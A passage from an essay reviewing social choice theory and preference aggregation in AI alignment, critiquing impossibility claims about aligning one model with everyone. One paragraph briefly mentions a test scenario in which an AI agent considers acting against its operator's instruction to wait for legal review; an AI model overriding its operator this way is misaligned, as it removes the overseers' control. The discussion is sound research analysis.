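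One comparison per rater is also enough to reveal the distribution if raters report whether their preference is stronger than a given threshold, and almost any threshold works. In the population that divides over length, half of the raters will report a strong preference for a much longer answer over a shorter one, but none will report a strong preference between answers of equal length. The developer can then tell that length divides them. This method requires every rater to mean the same thing by "strong".

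The claim about averages seems to contradict Shirali and colleagues, who say that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. The results differ because Ge and colleagues assume that the squares of each rater's weights sum to one. They need some such assumption because a rater who always chooses the better response makes the same choices whether the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 or 6 and 8. The assumption puts all raters on one scale, which depends on how the developer measures the features.

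For example, suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about brevity. Response a has 3 more units of detail than b and is 200 words longer. If the developer measures length in hundreds of words, a gains 3 for the first rater and loses 2 for the second, so it has the higher total. If the unit is 50 words instead, the loss is 4 and b has the higher total. Each rater's weight vector has norm 1 in both cases, and neither rater has changed any answer. The features inside a language model have no natural units that would determine which scale to use.

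The theorem also requires that the developer can ask about any combination of feature differences. Real responses rarely allow this, since more detailed responses tend to be longer.

Shirali and colleagues instead use repeated comparisons to correct Direct Preference Optimization for differences between people. They can do this partly when each comparison comes with another from the same rater. When someone of every type judges every pair, they can find the average reward exactly, using only the pairs on which all types agree. In the earlier example, three raters, one from each third of the population, all choose y about 7.1% of the time and all choose its rival about 2.5% of the time. The odds are about 2.85 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.85 is 1.05, which is the sum of the three raters' reward differences. But this method discards the roughly 90% of cases in which the three disagree. Shirali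 and colleagues prove that no method of direct training can use those cases and still guarantee the right answer. Fitting a separate reward model to each type does use them, but takes more resources.

### Best-of-three choices and response times

Raters can instead pick the best of three responses, and their choices can reveal which responses the same people tend to like. The proof in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* assumes that people's utilities for a fixed set of options follow a joint normal distribution. The choices determine that distribution's averages and correlations only up to a common multiplier. Multiplying each rater's utilities by a different positive number would not change their choices, so the common scale across raters comes from the assumed normal distribution.

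The researchers tested this by giving a model someone's ranking of four options and having it predict the person's preference between two others. On one set of sushi rankings, the new model was 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the standard model. On films there was almost no gain. The correlations made more difference when they chose two kinds of sushi for a menu. With the standard model, the menu had two kinds of tuna, which tend to please the same people. With the new one, sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate, replaced one of the tunas. The number of rankings the method needs grows with the square of the number of options, which is manageable for a menu but not for all the answers a chatbot could write.

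Response times carry information about how strongly a rater prefers a response, because people tend to decide faster when they care more. Echenique and colleagues use a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up as a random walk. The walk drifts toward the preferred response at speed v, and the rater chooses when it reaches a boundary at distance b in either direction. The probability that the rater chooses the preferred response is 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward difference of 2bv. Choices alone reveal at most the product bv, but response times help separate b from v.

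In the example where y wins half its comparisons, the raters with the weaker preference would take about 1.5 times as long on average as those with the stronger one. The method gives each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, and the weighted average approaches the true average drift as the data grows. The method works even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

The proof assumes that all raters have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. Treating drift as utility also assumes that one unit of drift represents the same amount of utility for everyone. If it doesn't, a person who weighs evidence quickly will count for more than a slower person who cares just as much. The basic model also leaves out the time spent reading the two chatbot answers, although an appendix discusses how to adjust for it. If raters knew that fast choices counted for more,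 they could exaggerate their preferences by hurrying.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They compared its estimate with the average of rewards fitted to each person separately. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, reached about 0.998 with response times and leveled off at about 0.994 without them. Response times therefore improved the estimate only slightly, and choosing between payments involves much less reading than choosing between chatbot answers. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, though collecting them would take little effort.

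### Rankings without any disagreement

Rankings can lose important information even when nobody disagrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows this by treating prompts, rather than raters, as the voters. The paper assumes that a language model has learned a fixed number of skills, m, and that further training only changes which skill it uses for which prompt. For every prompt, the developer knows the complete and correct ranking of the answers the skills would produce. But the language model can't distinguish all prompts, so it must often use one skill for many of them.

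Every training method based on rankings can provably fail badly when prompts far outnumber the skills or distinctions the model can make. For each method, some set of utilities fits the rankings, but under those utilities the trained model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m.

In a simple case, there are 100 skills, the model treats all prompts alike, and the prompts fall into ten equal groups, with a different skill ranked first in each. Whatever the training method, the model must use at least one of these ten skills no more than 10% of the time. The rankings are consistent with that skill being worth 1 on its own group's prompts, where the others are worth almost nothing, and with every skill being worth about 0.01 on all other prompts. Always using that skill would then give an average utility of about 0.109, but the trained model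 gets at most about 0.019. The full proof extends this to models that can distinguish some prompts, by choosing groups that look much the same however the model learns to sort them.

The utilities for each prompt add up to 1 in this example, so a common scale doesn't solve the problem if the developer sees only rankings. Random errors in the judgments can help, because the developer can infer differences in utility from them under the standard Bradley–Terry formula. But they don't help under another version, in which the chance of preferring a to b is u(a) / (u(a) + u(b)). Multiplying all the utilities for one prompt by ten leaves these chances unchanged, the same problem as in Sen's theorem, with prompts in place of raters. The loss can then grow in proportion to m.

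A few scores from each rater would recover most of what is lost by collecting only ordinal feedback. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that, with m alternatives, a number of scores per voter proportional to (log m)² keeps the loss within a constant factor. They suggest that raters could flag especially poor responses or say how strongly they prefer one response to another.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that preference data discourages careful reasoning. A method that backtracks to check for mistakes may be slightly worse than a direct one on most prompts and much better on a few. Suppose the backtracking method scores 0.9 on two prompts where the direct method scores 1, and 0.8 on a third where the direct method scores 0. Its total is higher, 2.6 to 2, but it loses two of the three comparisons. To test the idea, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct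 one that didn't for each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, usually preferred the answer without backtracking. That preference is sensible when both answers are right, and the experiment doesn't show that training on such choices makes a model worse overall. The argument matters more for tasks such as planning a trip, where only people can judge the result.

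### Facts about raters and decisions about fairness

In Zhao and colleagues' model, better data could in principle be enough, because one person could score the answers to every prompt on one scale. Data can also show whether the same people keep disagreeing, and how strong each of a rater's preferences is compared with that rater's others. To learn this, developers need to record who made each judgment, ask people more than once, or collect something besides a choice between two responses.

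To compare different people, each method needs an assumption that puts raters on one scale, because a rater's choices, scores and response times would look the same if the rater cared ten times as much and expressed it ten times more weakly. Some of these assumptions are partly factual. For example, psychologists can test whether people are equally cautious. But giving everyone's weights the same length is easier to defend with the view that it is fair for each person to have the same total influence. Someone could reasonably object that a person who depends on a chatbot for medical information should count for more than a person who hardly uses it. Measuring preferences in money would provide a common unit, but a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

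The comparison doesn't have to be exact, as Sen also pointed out in 1970. In the first example, rater 1 gains 10 points from a and rater 2 gains 2 from b, so b is better overall only if one of rater 2's points is worth more than five of rater 1's. Anyone who thinks people's points differ in value by at most a factor of three can still choose a. The choice was much less secure when y won half its comparisons, because its supporters gained 3 units for every 1.95 that its opponents lost. There, y stops being the better response if the opponents' units are worth about 1.54 times as much. A developer who fits separate rewards to raters could calculate this factor for any two responses and see which choices depend on a precise comparison between people.

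## The claim that universally aligned AI is impossible

Several papers use results like Arrow's and Sen's to argue that no AI model can be aligned with everyone. The broadest recent version comes from Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, who argues that alignment is neither well defined nor achievable in general, partly because people's values conflict. Whether such claims are true depends on what "aligned with everyone" means. It could mean any of these:

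- Everyone gets the response they like best.
- The developer combines people's preferences by a rule that meets certain conditions, such as Arrow's or Sen's.
- The model does only what everyone finds acceptable.

Suppose two users ask about party X. One most wants the model to call the party fascist, and the other most wants it to deny this. No theorem is needed to show that a model that has to give everyone the same answer can't give both users their favorite. But it can still give a neutral answer, which both would accept.

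Arrow's theorem doesn't show that somebody must be dissatisfied with the result. Arrow's and Sen's conditions concern how a rule behaves across all possible preference profiles. If every rater had the same ranking, a Bradley–Terry fit would put everyone's favorite first, even though it violates Arrow's independence condition on other profiles. Majority voting between two responses meets all of Arrow's conditions, yet it can leave 49% of people with a response they find unacceptable.

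### Principles that conflict for a single person

The argument by Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doesn't depend on people disagreeing. It comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people living at different levels of welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can meet these four conditions:

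- Some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Raising everyone's welfare and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- If some people have high welfare and enough others have low welfare, putting everyone at a given level in between is at least as good.
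- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.

Suppose the excellent population has a million people, each with a welfare of 100, and that a life with a welfare of 3 or less is barely worth living. If we raise the million to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1, the second condition implies that the result is no worse. The third implies that putting everyone at 2 is at least as good as that, if we added enough people. The fourth implies that putting everyone at 3 is better still. So a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than the excellent one, which contradicts the first condition.

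Eckersley argues that strong moral intuitions support every condition, that any objective which ranks all outcomes must violate at least one, and that people don't agree on which one to give up. He concludes that systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have such an objective. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the objective still gives each outcome a single number.

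The theorem is sound, but it shows that one person's principles can conflict, which doesn't mean that a model can't serve different people. Großmann cites Eckersley's paper as using social choice results, but its main theorems are about the welfare of populations. Those theorems matter for systems that influence who will exist or how long people live, such as one that allocates medical resources, and much less for one that answers questions about necklaces. Philosophers can also reject one of the theorem's conditions, as some do by accepting that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better than a smaller population of very good ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into an AI system now, but that is a judgment about how to act without consensus, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

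Eckersley also suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, because it assumes that we can't compare different people's preferences and that people need an incentive to report their preferences honestly. The first point is fair, although developers still have to justify how they compare preferences. The second confuses Arrow's theorem with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, since none of Arrow's conditions is about honesty.

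Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. The system can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but then at least two of the four comparisons must stay unranked, because any three would determine the fourth. Alternatively, it can give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one condition has at least a 25% chance of being violated. For a cycle of n conditions, this minimum is 1/n.

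Leaving some pairs unranked also avoids Arrow's theorem. A developer could rank one response above another only when every rater does. This rule is transitive, satisfies unanimity and independence, and has no dictator when there are two or more raters, but it leaves unranked any pair on which raters disagree. The model still needs a way to handle those cases. Eckersley lists options including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, but admits that none is ideal.

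### One model for people who want different things

Mishra recommends "narrow" alignment, with particular groups of users or for particular tasks, on the basis of Sen's theorem, which yields a conflict only for some preference profiles. But Sen's theorem needs only two people, and Arrow's applies to any group of two or more raters, so both also apply to a model for one school or profession. Narrowing the group helps only if its members agree more than the public does.

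Mishra concedes it may seem obvious that no model can respect everyone's private preferences. If people want one model to do incompatible things, it is obvious, and the theorem adds nothing.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present an impossibility result about fitting a single reward to everyone's comparisons. They start from the fact that the pooled fit tries to match the average of different groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much data each group supplies. A group with unusual tastes therefore gets a reward model that differs from the one its own data would produce. They conclude that the trained language model must serve this group worse than a model trained for it alone. The loss is larger when the group's choices are more distinctive and when other groups supply more of the data. (The printed bound is proportional to the product of these two quantities,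 but the steps of the proof give its square, so the guaranteed loss is very small for groups that differ only slightly.)

If two groups' ideal models differ, no single model can match both, so a proof is needed only to show how large the loss is. The proposed solution, MaxMin-RLHF, has the same limit because it also trains one model, which favors the worst-off group. Suppose each of two groups values its own favorite response at 1 and the other group's favorite at 0. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, MaxMin-RLHF gives each response half the time, and each group gets half the value its own model would give it.

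The result also doesn't show that using a single reward is the problem. By the minimax theorem, the ideal MaxMin model is also the ideal model for one reward function, a suitably weighted average of the groups' rewards. In principle, a developer could train the same model on that function with ordinary reinforcement learning. The problem with pooling feedback is that a group's influence depends on how much data it supplies.

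The first experiment supports this reading. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and wanted positive reviews, while a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on a single pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews. The MaxMin model wrote short, positive reviews, so the two groups' wishes were compatible.

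In a second experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different instructions. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

This is good evidence that pooling can leave out a minority's preferences, since a coin toss would have predicted the minority's choices better in the last three rows. The evidence that MaxMin fixes the problem is weaker. Judged by the two groups' standards, the MaxMin model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% and 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% for the single-reward model when the groups were split ten to one. But the data for MaxMin seem to have come equally from both groups. With equal groups, the single-reward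 model reached 56.0% and 52.0%, and a test on 50 prompts can't reliably detect differences that small.

### Representativeness, robustness and cost

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that RLHF can't simultaneously represent diverse values, withstand attacks and changed conditions, and remain computationally practical. They assume that the data needed to represent everyone grows with the population, and that the number of contexts to search to protect against every disturbance grows exponentially. They estimate that global representation would take 10 to 100 million samples, while developers now collect thousands.

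Their definitions are much weaker than this argument requires. They call a model representative if the developer's estimate of its average value to people is close to the true average. A model that everybody hates passes this test as long as the developer knows they hate it. The amount of data needed also doesn't grow with the population. If people rate a model from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 26,500 people will give the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Choosing among many possible models takes more data, but as in Qiu's results on sampling, the extra amount depends on how flexible the models are.

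The argument about robustness has a similar gap. Sahoo and colleagues define robustness using disturbances drawn at random, but their argument about the resources required concerns finding the worst possible disturbance, which is far harder. Under their definition, a developer could test 3,000 random disturbances and, if none brought the model's average value below the minimum, be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand would.

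A model that answers every prompt with the same polite refusal could meet all three definitions if people's average rating of it is just above the minimum. The trilemma therefore doesn't follow from these definitions without a further requirement, such as that the model be close to the best available.

Sahoo and colleagues call the trilemma an informal statement, support it with sketches rather than a full proof, and say their worst-case reasoning may overstate the costs. The practical tensions they describe are plausible. For instance, recruiting more varied raters costs more and can give attackers more ways to corrupt the data. But they estimate that current systems are far from any theoretical limit, and warn that developers could use results like theirs to excuse biased models.

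### When no action is acceptable to everyone

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, address the question of acceptability directly. In their model, every group judges each action in each context to be either acceptable or unacceptable. A model is universally aligned if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. Their main argument has three premises:

1. Each group's judgments are consistent.
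2. In some context, one group accepts an action that another group rejects.
3. Every action the model might take is acceptable to at least one group.

They conclude that no single model can be aligned with all groups, but this doesn't follow. The two users who asked about party X disagree about whether the blunt answer is acceptable, so the second premise holds. But both accept the neutral answer, so the model can give that answer every time. The third premise is supposed to exclude refusals and empty answers, but a refusal satisfies it whenever at least one group finds refusing acceptable.

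The argument needs a stronger premise, that in some context no available action is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues may have had this in mind, since their proposition also describes the groups' moral frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint in specific contexts". With that premise, the conclusion follows from the definition without any social choice theory. Such contexts surely exist for some questions, but moral disagreement alone isn't enough to show that they do.

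Nor can a developer rule such contexts out by checking that every two groups could agree on something:

| | Blunt answer | Neutral answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Group 2 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Group 3 | accepts | rejects | accepts |

Any two of these groups accept a common response, but no response is acceptable to all three.

Habib and colleagues also argue that combining preferences can produce a model that is misaligned with every group. Suppose each of N groups accepts only its own action. They say the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that an algorithm that maximises fairness or welfare will choose each action with probability 1/N, so every group will sometimes get an action it rejects.

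The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about strategyproofness, not welfare, so it does not imply that a developer should choose each of the N groups' preferred actions with equal probability. If the groups are the same size, every mixture of these actions gives the same total welfare, including always choosing group 1's action, which is perfectly aligned with group 1. If one group is larger than the others, always choosing its action gives the highest total. The equal mixture does follow if the developer wants to maximise the worst-off group's chance of getting its action. That mixture is misaligned with every group, but the groups might prefer it to one group getting its action every time.

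A third result replaces yes-or-no judgments with degrees. Each group values its own favorite action at 1 and every other action at ε, and counts a model as aligned if the average value of its actions is at least τ. An equal mixture gives each group ε + (1 − ε)/N, which is too low once

N > (1 − ε) / (τ − ε)

With ε at 0.2 and τ at 0.5, the mixture satisfies two groups, who each get 0.6, but not three, who each get 0.47. The arithmetic is right, but it again assumes an equal mixture, and it also assumes that no compromise action exists. An action worth 0.6 to everyone would satisfy any number of groups. Habib and colleagues add that one group with such a sharp preference is enough to make universal alignment impossible, but one such group isn't enough if the other groups can accept its favorite.

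### Choosing conditions to suit the decision

Dai and Fleisig respond to arguments from Arrow's theorem by saying that the properties an aggregation method should have depend on the decision. They contrast choosing the best explanation of a math problem with choosing how to discuss a conspiracy theory. They also cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda count often works well but that central moral questions may call for majority rule. They consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the result is a set of scores.

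Conitzer and colleagues use impossibility theorems to guide the choice of an aggregation rule. Arrow's theorem implies that developers who want to avoid concentrating power should weaken independence, and they can then compare the rules that remain. Chatbots often produce near-identical responses, so a rule that isn't distorted by duplicates is especially valuable. Protection against people voting under several names matters for feedback collected online but not for a show of hands.

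Even treating everyone equally isn't always desirable. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that a system may affect some people more than others, which could justify giving those people more weight. It adds that a system that ignores everyone also treats them equally.

These replies weaken the arguments that rely on Arrow's or Sen's conditions, but they don't help when people want incompatible things, because even a well-chosen rule leaves some of them without what they want. One response is to ask people to agree on a procedure instead of on values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the view that a system can count as aligned if people regard the process that set its objectives as legitimate, even if they still disagree about what the objectives should be. The paper objects that agreement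 on a procedure leaves other causes of misalignment in place. Großmann objects that this view only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Moving the problem could still be progress, since people who will never agree about party X may agree to settle the model's behavior by a vote.

### Separate models for separate people

Separate models or settings can give everyone their favorite, as separate answers about party X can. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who split up and eat at different restaurants. Developers could group people in advance, for example by country, or after seeing the feedback. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a developer can personalize from judgments that must apply to all users.

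Personalisation fails when an answer tailored to one user harms other people, and some decisions can't be made separately for each user. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a US federal government system that affects every citizen. They also warn that AI systems with different goals may conflict.

Agents serving different users can handle shared resources badly even when nobody wants to harm anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own AI agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64%. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything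 fell from 66% to 10%. In another setting, groups shared a food order or a lodging booking, and the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

These are failures of coordination, and better instructions fixed some of them. When Paliskara and colleagues gave separate agents stricter booking rules in a simulated clinic, the Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the single agent without those rules. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value helped with the computing budget. But no instruction could give every researcher a full share of a budget that is too small, and ranking jobs by value means deciding whose job matters more, so the group still needs a collective decision.

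### Inclusive answers and abstention

A model could also give one answer that covers several views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls an answer "Overton-pluralistic" if it brings together all the reasonable answers to a question. Everyone may find such an answer acceptable, even if no one likes it best.

How well a model seems to represent different views depends on the test. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a modified benchmark. The original version asks an AI judge whether a user would feel that the whole response represents their view, which often favors answers that take one side. The researchers changed the question to whether the response contains at least one perspective that matches the user's, which favors broader answers. The revised question doesn't distinguish between a user who is content to see their view included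 and one who objects to what appears beside it. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include.

When no substantive answer is acceptable to everyone, a model can decline to act or ask a human. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) claim in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders, but they count consistently waiting for human input as a valid response.

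Abstaining avoids the problem only if everyone finds abstention acceptable. In one of Libert and colleagues' test scenarios, an AI agent detects a chemical leak after its operator has told it to wait for a legal review. Waiting could let the chemicals spread, so doing nothing is itself disputed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that referring every contested decision to a human doesn't scale. Current models may not abstain reliably either. Libert and colleagues tested nine models on three scenarios and found that rewording a scenario without changing its moral content could shift how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points.

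### What developers should disclose and measure

Mishra proposes that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model's training and limitations, and thinks the simplest solution is for all of them to agree on one rule. In the necklace cycle, the fitted ranking changed when raters compared one pair twice as often, so auditors would also need to know how the developer chose the pairs and the raters, and whether it kept minority verdicts. A single rule would make models easier to compare, but it conflicts with Dai and Fleisig's point that different decisions call for different rules.

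Several proposals for disclosure do not depend on an impossibility theorem. Sahoo and colleagues want developers to be required to disclose representativeness for each demographic group, robustness against specified attacks, and how they divided their alignment budget. Their measure of representativeness is only the error in an estimate, so publishing how each group rates the model would be more informative. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what their safety rules exclude, who decided this, and whether the rules suppress some groups' views more than others'.

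Habib and colleagues propose benchmarks that test how a model behaves when no answer is acceptable to everyone, including whether it violates minorities' constraints disproportionately or has an implicit dictator. A single dataset can't reveal a dictator, because a model that always sides with one group may just be following the majority. They also suggest testing what happens when the groups' weights change. If the model still sided with the same group after that group became a small minority, that would be much stronger evidence of a dictator.

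They also recommend asking raters which responses they approve of and which they would veto, instead of only which of two is better. This is probably their most useful proposal, because it would test the premise their argument depends on. With approval data, a developer could count the prompts for which no candidate response is acceptable to every group. Making the vetoes binding would be riskier. In the table of three groups, the vetoes would eliminate every response, so the developer would need a fallback rule. Groups could also gain by vetoing responses they find acceptable to force the choice toward their favorite.
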